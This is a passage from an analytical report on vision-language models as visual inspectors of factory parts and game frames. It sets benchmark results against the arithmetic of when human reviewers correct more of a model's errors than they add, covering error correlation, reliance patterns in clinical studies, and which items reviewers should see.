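LLaVA-1.5 gains 30 points on VisA when paired with PatchCore, but almost all of the gain comes from PatchCore's own accuracy. On RAD, the pair matches PatchCore to the decimal in balanced accuracy, precision, sensitivity and F1, so the VLM seems merely to repeat the detector's verdicts there, although Peng and colleagues argue that it does more than that. Adding Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the better of these two VLMs, raises PatchCore's score by two points on MVTec-AD and lowers it by about two on each of the other sets.

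Combining PatchCore with the VLM helps most on materials with a natural texture. PatchCore often mistakes the grain of leather for damage, and its balanced accuracy there is 78%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone scores 97% on leather, and together they reach 100%. The combination hardly helps on the capsules in VisA. No rule for combining the two verdicts could help much there, because PatchCore catches only 32% of the faulty items and the VLM alone catches only 28%.

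The better results rely on PatchCore, which needs a stock of pictures of each product, so the factory can no longer switch to a new product just by changing the instructions.

### Game glitches and clean reference frames

Video games have no single faultless sample to compare against, because the scene keeps changing. In *RefGlitch-Bench*, Yu, Wiens and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier frame from the same video can serve instead. They altered an open-source shooting game to produce five kinds of glitch, such as floating objects and missing body parts, and collected 500 frames with a glitch and 500 without. For each frame, they hand-picked a similar one without glitches. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the precision they report.

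| | Glitches caught, frame alone | Glitches caught, with reference | False alarms, frame alone | False alarms, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 64% | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 61% | 98% | 26% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 76% | 4% | 30% |

Giving GPT-5 a reference image nearly doubled the number of glitches it caught, with little downside. This doesn't fit well with the idea that ordinary VLMs can't use a second image. The type of fault may explain the difference, since a missing arm is easier to describe in words than a faint scratch. With a reference, Gemini 3 Flash Preview caught nearly every glitch but also flagged most of the glitch-free frames, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. Yu and colleagues suggest that it mistook harmless changes, such as a small camera shift, for glitches.

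Choosing reference frames by hand is impractical for hours of video. The best automatic rule Yu and colleagues tried was to use the latest frame that the model had labeled clean. With this rule, GPT-5 detected 48% of the glitches, about halfway between its two results in the table.

The rule's weakness is that when the model misses a glitch, that frame can become the reference for later ones. In a test on 1,000 frames of real gameplay, a third of the chosen references contained a glitch. The model, which the paper doesn't name, wrongly flagged 84% of glitch-free frames when the reference was bad and 58% when it was good. It also caught fewer glitches with a bad reference (82%) than with a good one (94%). Some of this difference may come from the videos, because bad references turn up only in videos where the model has already missed a glitch.

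### Poor pictures and leading questions

Factories may not want to send pictures of their products to an outside company, and a model small enough to run on site avoids this. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such models, mostly with about 4 billion parameters, on questions about 410 pictures from MVTec-AD and VisA. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and 12 graduate-level experts spent about 560 hours checking them. For comparison, the study also ran the test on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano.

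Poor image quality lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The researchers blurred half of the pictures, as if the product were moving, and darkened the rest. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy over all the multiple-choice questions fell from 93.8% to 93.0%, and the small models lost between 1 and 2.5 points. Losses were larger on some tasks; for example, GPT-5 Nano fell from 80% to 73% on questions about faults where it had a reference picture.

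The type of product mattered more. On questions about faults in a single picture, Qwen3-VL-4B got 80% right for simple objects such as bottles and screws but 61% for cables, transistors and circuit boards. Gemini 3 Flash got 88% right for the simple objects and 76% for the others. Both models could name these complicated objects almost perfectly, so a model that can recognise a circuit board evidently can't always identify its faults.

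Reference pictures had mixed effects here too. When given one, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on questions about faults rose from 77% to 85%, while the older InternVL2-4B's fell from 58% to 46%. Gemini 3 Flash's hardly changed. A factory that wants to use reference pictures would have to test whether they help its model.

The wording of a question can also make a model miss a defect that it would otherwise report. When asked whether a cable had any defects, one small model correctly reported exposed, frayed copper wires. When asked to confirm that the same cable had no major defects, it replied that the insulation was intact. This is a single example, but a hurried inspector could easily phrase a question that way. MiniCPM-V 4.0 also correctly handled only 59% of questions about things that weren't in the picture, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Flash.

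Arunan and colleagues also asked for written answers, which GPT-5 graded from 1 to 5 using the experts' answers as a reference. Qwen3-VL-4B had scored 98% on multiple-choice questions about what an object is and what it looks like. Its written answers on the same subject averaged less than 4, and across all subjects only 73% of its written answers scored 3 or higher. People who checked a sample of the grades agreed with 94% of them.

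### The models of late 2026

Most of the scores so far come from 2024 and 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. RealityBench tests 26 models, including several from the second half of 2026. Its 1,378 pictures are computer renderings of solar installations and car repairs, so a program can work out from the scene whether each photo is adequate and what it shows. Judging a photo inadequate is different from finding a product faulty, but the models have to check small parts against a written requirement, which is close to what an inspector does. In this report's terms, accepting an inadequate photo is a miss, and rejecting an adequate one is a false alarm.

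| | Inadequate photos accepted | Adequate photos rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 38% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra had the best F1, 0.61. A single human checker who had no part in designing the program would score about 0.59, so the best models perform about as well as one person. GPT-6 Astra cost about two cents per picture and Claude Opus 5.5 about one.

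The answer key is open to dispute. In a final check, the program agreed with the majority of human raters on 82% of the photos. When they disagreed, the program was usually stricter, and it rejected 13 of the 33 photos that most people accepted. So people would probably also have accepted some of the photos counted as the models' misses.

The models' accuracy varies widely by task. They read most printed labels almost perfectly, averaging 90% or more on eight of the ten reading tasks. They averaged 67% when judging whether a particular bolt was present, and the best model reached 82%. They averaged 57% when judging whether a wire touched the roof, not far above guessing, and the best model reached 74%. Reading a tape measure was hardest. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, were each within an eighth of an inch only 36% of the time. Tape measures were also the hardest task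 on real photographs, where the models ranked in much the same order as on the renderings.

### Kinds of error

A model that misses a fault may deny it in convincing detail. One of the game frames shows a robot without its right arm. GPT-5, given only that frame, wrote that it had inspected the robot and that "all geometry is present". When it also had a reference frame showing both arms, it noticed the empty shoulder socket. The first answer alone would give a reader no hint of the error, because it reads just like a careful inspection of a flawless frame.

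**Invented faults.** In the tape-measure task, every adequate photo shows a tape within five degrees of upright. The 26 models called these tapes tilted 75% of the time on average. They did so more often when the photographer had tilted the camera, so they seem to judge the tape against the edges of the picture rather than the solar panel. They made this error in 97% of their wrong rejections in that task. The models applied the rule itself correctly, nearly always rejecting a photo once they had reported a tilted tape. Straighter photos might therefore reduce the wrong rejections, but a clearer rule would help little.

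A model, like a person new to a product, can't always tell a design choice from damage. Yu and colleagues note that in games, a deliberate visual effect can look like a glitch in a single frame. When Yao and colleagues told Anomaly-R1 which defects occur in each product and that it could ignore other small differences, its accuracy on VisA rose from 75% to 79%. On a set of metal parts, sensitivity rose from 74% to 93%, but precision fell from 78% to 71%. The list of likely defects may have led the model to report some that weren't there.

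A model can correctly flag an item as faulty but misdescribe the flaw. When Jiang and colleagues showed GPT-5 an electronic part with a splash of solder on it, its reasoning described cut-off pins. A yes-or-no test would count "faulty" as correct. Such cases may be common. On VisA, GPT-5 flagged 95% of the faulty items, but the boxes it drew located only 31% of the flaws, even though an overlap of 10% was enough to count. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 97% and 17%.

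Some of those boxes were probably in the right place but too large, since a box fails the test if its area is more than ten times that of the flaw, even if it surrounds the flaw. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to become Anomaly-R1, which raised the share of flaws it located on MVTec-AD from 13% to 74%. With a model that lacked this training, a repair worker who checked only the marked spot would often find nothing wrong and might well put a faulty part back on the line.

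## When a reviewer corrects more errors than they add

A repair worker who puts a faulty part back on the line changes a correct verdict to a wrong one. Whether review raises accuracy depends on how often reviewers make this mistake, how often they correct wrong verdicts, and how many verdicts were correct and wrong before review.

Call the model's accuracy a. The correction rate, c, is the share of the model's wrong verdicts that are right after review. The spoiling rate, s, is the share of its right verdicts that are wrong after review. Then:

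accuracy after review = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

The first part counts the right verdicts that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong ones that the reviewer fixes. The result is higher than a only if (1 − a)c is larger than as, which means:

c/s > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the model's ratio of right to wrong verdicts. A model with 90% accuracy gives nine right verdicts for each wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong verdict as to spoil a right one. At 99% accuracy, they must be more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who spoils 2% of the 99% model's right verdicts will lower its accuracy even if they fix all its mistakes.

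The table shows the results of one hypothetical reviewer checking 10,000 items from four models. The reviewer corrects half of the wrong verdicts and changes 5% of the right ones to wrong.

| Model's accuracy | Ratio needed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 1,500 | 350 | 81.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 500 | 450 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 250 | 475 | 92.8% |
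| 99% | 99 | 50 | 495 | 94.6% |

This reviewer's ratio is 10. They raise the weakest model's accuracy by more than 11 points and lower the strongest model's by more than four. Their skill and care are the same in every row, but the strongest model makes fewer errors for them to correct and gives more correct verdicts for them to spoil. Their review leaves accuracy unchanged when the model's accuracy is c/(c + s), here about 91%.

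### Why a better model is harder to improve

The same arithmetic applies when a language model checks its own answers, and the rates are easy to measure there. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave several models a set of maths problems and then asked each problem again. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% for Llama3-8B, a small model, but fell from 93.6% to 92.1% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo corrected its wrong answers at 7.5 times the rate at which it spoiled its right ones, compared with 5.4 times for Llama3-8B. But because GPT-4 Turbo had fewer wrong answers to correct, it needed a ratio of 14.6 to gain anything, while Llama3-8B needed only 2.4.

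Telling a reviewer to look harder for mistakes may not help. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to find errors in its answers, its correction rate on the maths problems rose from 45% to 48%, but its spoiling rate rose from 8% to 22%. By the formula, that would leave its accuracy at about 69%, below where it started. Human reviewers may react differently, but a supervisor who urges them to be more critical should check both rates.

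Another round of review also has limited benefit. If the rates stay the same, each round moves accuracy closer to c/(c + s), as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows for language models. The paper calls this value an upper bound, which is correct for a model that starts below it, but a model that starts above it gets worse with every round. The reviewer in the table would lower the 99% model's accuracy to 94.6% in the first round and about 92.5% in the second.

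In practice, c and s would probably change with the model. A stronger model's remaining mistakes are likely to be ones that people also find hard, so reviewers may correct a smaller share of them, which would lower c. Reviewers may also learn to overrule a good model less often, so they may spoil fewer of its right verdicts, which would lower s. If the model's accuracy rises from 90% to 99% and c stays the same, s must be below one-eleventh of its previous limit for review to help. So even if review helped in a trial with last year's model, it may not help after an upgrade.

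### When misses and false alarms have different costs

The condition above treats every error alike. To bring in costs, a factory has to count the two kinds separately. Review saves money if this sum is larger than the cost of the reviewer's time:

(misses removed − misses added) × cost of a miss + (false alarms removed − false alarms added) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a model performs like the lenient inspector in the earlier batch of 10,000 parts, and a reviewer checks every part. The reviewer is good at clearing false alarms but also clears some real faults.

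| | Model alone | Removed by review | Added by review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20 | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| False alarms | 198 | 120 | 50 | 128 |

Accuracy rises from 97.8% to 98.4%. The reviewer's ratio of c to s is about 90, twice the 45 needed to improve accuracy. There are 70 fewer false alarms, but eight more faulty parts reach the customer. If a miss costs $20 and a false alarm $1, the cost of errors rises from $598 to $688. This review reduces the cost of errors only if a miss costs less than 8.75 times as much as a false alarm.

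The cost of the reviewer's time can matter even more. At one cent a second and five seconds a part, checking the whole batch costs $500. A perfect reviewer would eliminate all $598 in error costs, so the factory would save only $98 after paying for the review.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to one case at a time. Its model predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. An expert should check a prediction if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of that error, exceeds the cost of the check plus the expected cost of the expert's own mistakes. In the paper's main example, a miss costs 100, a false alarm 3 and a check 1. If the expert is never wrong, a "safe" prediction is worth checking once its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a warning once it exceeds 33%.

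If the expert is right only 95% of the time, the limit for "safe" predictions barely moves, to 1.2%, but no warning is worth checking. For example, acting on a warning that is as likely to be wrong as right leads to an average loss of 1.5. Checking it leads to an average loss of about 3.6, of which 1 is for the check and about 2.6 is for the risk of an expert error, mostly the risk of cancelling a real warning. This assumes that the expert errs equally often on warm and cool days, so an expert who was reluctant to cancel warnings would do better.

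Few factories know exactly what a missed defect costs them. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* describes a way around the same problem in medicine, by asking how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. Someone who would treat at a 5% risk but no lower regards an untreated disease as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A quality manager could similarly say how likely a defect must be before a part is worth scrapping.

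### Errors on the same items

A reviewer can correct a verdict only if they can see what the model got wrong. Suppose a person and a model are each right 90% of the time when they judge alone. Error correlation measures how far they tend to be wrong on the same items. At 0, an error by one says nothing about whether the other is wrong. At 1, two equally accurate judges make exactly the same errors. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula for the share of items on which both are wrong, where e is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation:

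both wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

With two error rates of 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Error correlation | Both right | Only the model right | Only the person right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 83.25% | 6.75% | 6.75% | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

If the model's and reviewer's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share of items where the reviewer could correct the model is 4.5%, down from 9% when errors are independent. Even if the reviewer settled every disagreement correctly, accuracy would reach only 94.5%, compared with 99% for independent errors.

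If a reviewer and a model are both 90% accurate, replacing every model verdict with the reviewer's doesn't improve accuracy. When their errors are independent, the reviewer corrects 90% of the model's mistakes and wrongly overturns 10% of its correct verdicts. When their errors have a correlation of 0.5, those rates fall to 45% and 5%. The ratio of the two rates is 9 in both cases, the break-even value for a model that is 90% accurate, so the reviewer has to overrule the model selectively to improve on it.

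Correcting more errors than they add is harder for reviewers when the model is more accurate than they are. If the model is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 85%, with independent errors, they disagree on 18.5% of items, and the model is right in 77% of those disagreements. The reviewer must therefore resolve more than 77% of the disagreements correctly to improve on the model's accuracy. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, this threshold rises to 86%.

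Guo and colleagues also state a threshold for error correlation, above which no method based on the two judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge. The threshold as printed is of no use for inspection. They put it at 0.8 for two judges with 80% accuracy, but their formula gives 3.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. The formula is an approximation for judges who do little better than guessing.

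Some evidence suggests that people and machines make fairly different errors on images. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked 145 people to name the object in pictures distorted with noise, choosing from 16 possible answers and rating their confidence as low, medium or high. They collected 28,997 human judgements across 4,800 pictures. Five image classifiers, all of an older type than VLMs, judged the same pictures.

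The researchers then fitted a statistical model to pairs of judges. It treats each judge as having a hidden score for every possible answer, and estimates the correlation between the two judges' scores. This was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, and about 0.7 for two people or two machines. These figures can't be used directly in the table above, which uses correlations between errors.

The same statistical model combined the two judges' answers. A person paired with a machine often did better than two people or two machines, even when one member of the pair was less accurate than the other, but only if the difference in accuracy was small. Steyvers and colleagues call this complementarity. It is a different test from synergy because it compares the pair with other pairs. No one in the experiment reviewed a machine's answer. Because the statistical model did all the combining, the results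 show how much information the two sets of judgements contain, and a human reviewer may well use less of it.

On the noisiest pictures, the full method was right 74.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 73.8% without the people's confidence ratings and to 70.1% without the machines' confidence scores.

### Why the more confident judge may be wrong

When a reviewer and a model disagree, choosing the more confident verdict can fail even if both are well calibrated, meaning that 90% of the verdicts each gives with 90% confidence are right.

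Trusting whichever judge is more confident can be less accurate than relying on either one alone, even when both are well calibrated. Suppose a person is 95% confident that each of 1,000 parts is sound, and 950 of them are. The model flags 60 parts as faulty with 83% confidence, including all 50 faulty ones, so it is right about 990 parts. The person is more confident than the model about the 60 parts on which they disagree, but is wrong about 50 of them. If the person and the model swap roles on another 1,000 parts, each is right about 1,940 of the 2,000 parts, or 97%. Trusting the more confident judge gets 1,900 right, or 95%.

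Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for combining judges' calibrated confidence will sometimes do worse than the less accurate judge, unless it essentially always follows the same judge. The only exception such a rule can make is to let the other judge overrule when certain, because a calibrated judge who is certain is never wrong. This supports asking reviewers to overrule only obvious mistakes, although people who feel certain are not always right.

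The theorem covers worst cases, so it does not mean that combining judgements usually fails. It does not limit the method of Steyvers and colleagues, because that method uses pictures with known answers to learn how the two judges behave together. A factory could do the same with a batch of parts whose condition it already knows.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Reviewers can also misjudge how much evidence the model's agreement adds. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. But if both relied on the same shadow on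 the same X-ray, the AI's flag might add nothing, and the chance would still be near 6.5%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

To see what this does to a partnership, Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a person and an AI estimate an unknown quantity. They define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person combines the two estimates as if there were no overlap. If the person's own evidence is as strong as what they knew beforehand, the formulas give these results:

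| Overlap | When the person with AI does best |
|---|---|
| 45% | When the AI's evidence is up to about 1.5 times as strong as the person's |
| 67% | When it is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as strong |
| 85% | Never |

Once the AI's evidence is stronger than this, the AI does better alone. At 67% overlap, an AI below the range makes the person do worse than they would without it. In this model, a person makes a strong AI's results worse because they count some evidence twice. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always add something, however strong the AI became. Training or better displays could therefore raise the point at which the reviewer starts to make results worse, though the paper doesn't test this experimentally.

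To allow for overlap, a reviewer also needs to know how good the model is, which they may not know for a new product. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when a person can be sure of gaining from advice whose quality they don't know. If the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the advice has at least some minimum link to the truth, the person always gains by moving slightly towards the AI's estimate wherever it differs from what their own estimate would predict. If the errors are positively correlated, a gain is certain only when the AI is good enough, and the person inaccurate enough, to outweigh the correlation.

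Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and language models and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed weakened the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Forecasting is very different from inspecting parts. The guarantee also covers augmentation but not synergy.

### Eight reliance patterns

To learn what reviewers do with the AI's advice, one can record, for each item, whether the reviewer was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the final verdict was right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls the eight possible combinations reliance patterns. The last column of the table shows what happened to the AI's verdict.

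| Person at first | AI | Final verdict | Reliance pattern | AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | Left wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | Corrected |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | Spoiled |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | Kept |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | Left wrong |
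| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | Corrected |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | Spoiled |
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | Kept |

Some of the names are confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance", for instance, just means that a person who was wrong accepted advice that was right.

Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final verdict follows them. Campagner and colleagues prove that synergy then requires two things, and that together they are enough:

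- **Human correction:** the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice more often than they keep a wrong answer against right advice.
- **Algorithmic correction:** the person gives up a wrong answer for right advice more often than they give up a right answer for wrong advice.

Human correction makes the final verdicts more accurate than the AI's, and algorithmic correction makes them more accurate than the person's. If the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough to beat both, because verdicts that beat the AI's also beat the person's. Even counting cases where people change an answer the AI agreed with, the final verdicts are more accurate than the AI's only when corrected verdicts outnumber spoiled ones, which is the c/s condition again.

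### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in seven clinical cases. Clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. None of the AI systems was a VLM, and in five cases the researchers simulated the AI's advice. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | c/s | Ratio needed |
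|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

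The AI made the clinicians more accurate in all seven cases, but only the last three show synergy. The AI was slightly less accurate than the clinicians in those three cases and more accurate in the other four. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that people rely too much on a strong AI and stop catching its mistakes.

The pattern is clear, but their own counts don't support that explanation. In the four failures, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong gave up their answer only 9% to 15% of the time. In the colorectal case, which was a success, they did so 36% of the time. The damage in the failures came from under-reliance. When clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer 59% to 84% of the time. On the knee scans, for example, they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 238 times and gave up a right answer because of wrong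 advice 21 times.

The clinicians in the ulcerative colitis case were just as reluctant to change their answers, rejecting two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected them. They still achieved synergy because they were more accurate than the AI to start with, so they had fewer mistakes to correct. This suggests that when review fails to improve on a stronger model, the gap in accuracy is a more likely cause than a loss of vigilance.

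Synergy is also a yes-or-no label. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that it leaves out the size of the gain and the time and effort it took. The inflammatory-lesion case missed the threshold for synergy by half a percentage point, while the X-ray case exceeded it by nine points. The X-ray result is also the least certain, because it comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

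All the clinicians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. An inspector who sees the model's answer first has none of their own to defend, and could accept the model's too readily.

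## Which items the reviewer sees

A company that uses a model to save labour has to decide which items to send to a person. Reviewers can correct the model's errors only on those items.

### Five arrangements for the same batch

This example again uses a batch of 10,000 parts, 100 of them faulty. This time the model flags 95% of the faulty parts and 5% of the sound ones, for a total of 590 parts, 95 of them faulty. It passes the other 9,410, including five faulty ones. A reviewer rejects 90% of the faulty parts they look at and 10% of the sound ones.

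The reviewer could check only the parts the model flags, only the parts it passes, or every part. Alternatively, the reviewer and the model could each judge every part without seeing the other's verdict, and the factory could combine the verdicts with a rule. An "either" rule rejects a part if at least one of them finds it faulty, and a "both" rule rejects it only if they both do. Another option is deferral, in which the system sends the reviewer the parts it is unsure about and decides the rest itself.

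| Arrangement | Model errors it can correct | Parts the person inspects | Faulty share of those parts | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | None | 0 | n/a | 5 | 495 |
| Flagged parts only | False alarms | 590 | 16% | 14.5 | 49.5 |
| Passed parts only | Misses | 9,410 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 1,435.5 |
| Everything | Both kinds | 10,000 | 1% | 10 | 990 |
| "Both" rule | False alarms | 10,000 | 1% | 14.5 | 49.5 |
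| "Either" rule | Misses | 10,000 | 1% | 0.5 | 1,435.5 |
| Deferral | Both kinds, if the model is unsure | 930 | 5% | 5.9 | 98.1 |

The deferral row also assumes that the model has high confidence in 60 of its flags, of which 50 are right, and that the factory scraps those 60 parts without review. It assumes low confidence in the other 530 flags and in 400 of the parts the model passes, including four of the five faulty parts it passes.

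Checking only flagged parts gives the same result as the "both" rule, because either way the factory rejects a part only when the model and the person both find it faulty. But the person inspects 590 parts instead of 10,000. Similarly, checking only passed parts gives the same result as the "either" rule. Separate verdicts take more labour, but the model's verdict can't influence the person's.

Reviewing every part is no better here than manual inspection, because this reviewer judges each part the same way whatever the model's verdict. Full review improves on manual inspection only if the reviewer treats the verdict as evidence, for instance by requiring clearer signs of damage before rejecting a part that the model passed.

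The table also assumes that the person and the model make independent errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3 on both faulty and sound parts, checking the flagged parts leaves 244 false alarms instead of 49.5, because the same marks often mislead both the model and the reviewer. Checking the passed parts leaves 2.5 misses instead of 0.5.

### Reviewing only flagged items

Review of the flagged parts removes 445.5 false alarms and adds 9.5 misses. Ignoring labour, it pays unless a miss costs more than about 47 times as much as a false alarm. This figure is the product of two ratios:

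break-even cost of a miss, in false alarms = (share of false flags cleared ÷ share of true flags lost) × (false flags ÷ true flags)

The reviewer clears 90% of the false flags but also wrongly clears 10% of the true ones. Since there are 5.2 false flags for every true one, the reviewer clears about 47 false flags for each true flag lost. This break-even figure falls to 33 when the error correlation is 0.3.

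At $20 for a miss and $1 for a false alarm, review cuts the cost of errors from $595 to $339.50. The labour costs $29.50 at five cents a part. If a miss costs $100, review raises the cost of errors from $995 to about $1,500, and the factory should act on the model's flags without it.

Under this arrangement, accuracy rises from 95% to 99.4%, but balanced accuracy, which gives misses far more weight at this defect rate, falls from 95% to 92.5%.

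A reviewer who sees only flagged parts cannot raise sensitivity above the model's 95%, but the factory can set the model to flag more parts. If the model caught 99% of the faulty parts and flagged 15% of the sound ones, misses after review would fall from 14.5 to 10.9. The reviewer would then have 1,584 parts to check, and 9.9 of the 10.9 misses would be faulty parts that the model flagged but the reviewer passed.

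A contact-lens factory in South Korea works in roughly this way, according to Choi Eun-ji of the *Herald Business*. AI cameras pick out lenses with bubbles, scratches or chipped edges, and a worker takes the final action. The system does not appear to use a VLM. The company says the system has improved defect detection by 15% and that one worker can now inspect about 25,000 lenses in an eight-hour day, up from 3,000. These figures don't separate misses from false alarms, so they can't be used to work out how many defects the arrangement misses.

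People who see a model's flags may misjudge how much it missed. In *Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal*, Turkar, Dighe and Dantu (2025) sent a four-legged robot into a drainage pipe 66 metres long and 1.2 metres wide. GPT-5 marked suspicious areas in the robot's photos, and a second camera then took close-ups of them. Two experts from the canal's operator agreed with the model's reasoning for 61% of the marked areas on average, and eight other evaluators agreed for 74%.

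The experts also believed that the model had missed no significant defect in 94% of cases, compared with 60% for the other evaluators. Nobody checked these beliefs against a complete list of the pipe's defects, and Turkar and colleagues acknowledge that they still need an objective standard. They also report in their abstract that agreement reached 80% after the close-ups. The 80% seems to be the experts' average rating of the model's descriptions, 2.4 out of 3, which does not measure agreement.

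### How filtering changes the reviewer's queue

About one in six of the parts the model flags for the reviewer is faulty, compared with one in 100 in the whole batch and one in 1,882 among the parts it passes. At five seconds a part, checking the passed parts would take 13 hours and find at most five faults. Because people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, the reviewer would probably catch less than the 90% that the table assumes.

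Even if they did, they would add 209 false alarms for every miss they removed. Checking passed parts makes sense only when a miss is extremely serious or the reviewer rarely rejects a sound part. A reviewer who wrongly rejected only 0.1% of sound parts would add about two false alarms for every miss removed.

The mix of flagged parts also changes when the model improves. If a new model still caught 95% of the faults but flagged only 1% of the sound parts, the reviewer would see 194 parts, about half of them faulty. A reviewer with the same habits would remove 89 false alarms but still wrongly dismiss 9.5 faulty parts. Review would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than about nine times as bad as a false alarm, down from 47 times. After an upgrade, reviewers may need retraining so that they dismiss fewer flags.

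A fall in the factory's own defect rate has the opposite effect. At 0.1%, the original model would raise about 53 false flags for every true one, and the break-even figure would increase to about 470.

### Flagged frames at Electronic Arts

The game company Electronic Arts runs its games automatically for long periods to check for crashes, and nobody watches most of the recordings in full. Lu and colleagues, two of whom work there, tested whether a VLM could find visual bugs in 100 of these recordings, all from one shooting game. A standard video tool first reduced the recordings' 4,336,132 frames to 19,738 keyframes, which capture major changes in the picture. GPT-4.1 mini then checked each keyframe and flagged 2,002.

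One of the researchers had labelled every keyframe by hand. Averaged over the 100 videos, precision was 50% and accuracy was 72%. A tester who checked the flagged frames would find a bug in about half of them, and would look at only 0.05% of the original footage.

The video tool first cut the footage by a factor of 220, and the model then cut what remained by a factor of ten. Any bug that appears only between keyframes is lost before the model or a tester can see it.

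An earlier study, *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* (Lu, Senchenko and colleagues, 2025), found that keyframes showed the bug at least once in 98.79% of videos. But those were short clips that staff had recorded to show a particular bug, and nearly half of the keyframes in a typical clip showed it. The tool kept 1.9% of the frames in those clips and only 0.46% in the long recordings, so it could easily miss brief bugs more often in the long ones.

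The most important figure the researchers left out is sensitivity, which they could have calculated from their labels. Treating the averages as if they applied to all the keyframes together gives a rough estimate. Precision of 50% would mean 1,001 right flags and 1,001 wrong ones. Accuracy of 72% would mean about 5,530 wrong verdicts in total, and subtracting the wrong flags leaves about 4,530 missed bug frames. On these figures, the model caught about 18% of the frames that showed a bug.

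The true figure could be quite different, because the published averages weight short and long videos equally. The estimate also implies that 28% of the keyframes showed a bug, but Lu and colleagues describe such frames as rare.

The 72% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because passing every frame would have been just as accurate if the averages applied to all the frames together. When exactly half of a model's flags are right, flagging adds as many correct verdicts as it removes, so the model scores the same as one that flags nothing.

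Faults in menus and on-screen displays often last for several keyframes, so a tester can still find a bug if only one of its frames is flagged. For the same reason, the 1,001 correct flags may represent far fewer bugs. In a sample of 1,000 detections, 47% were error messages that the test system had printed on the screen. Lu and colleagues point out that a simple text-reading program could find those more cheaply.

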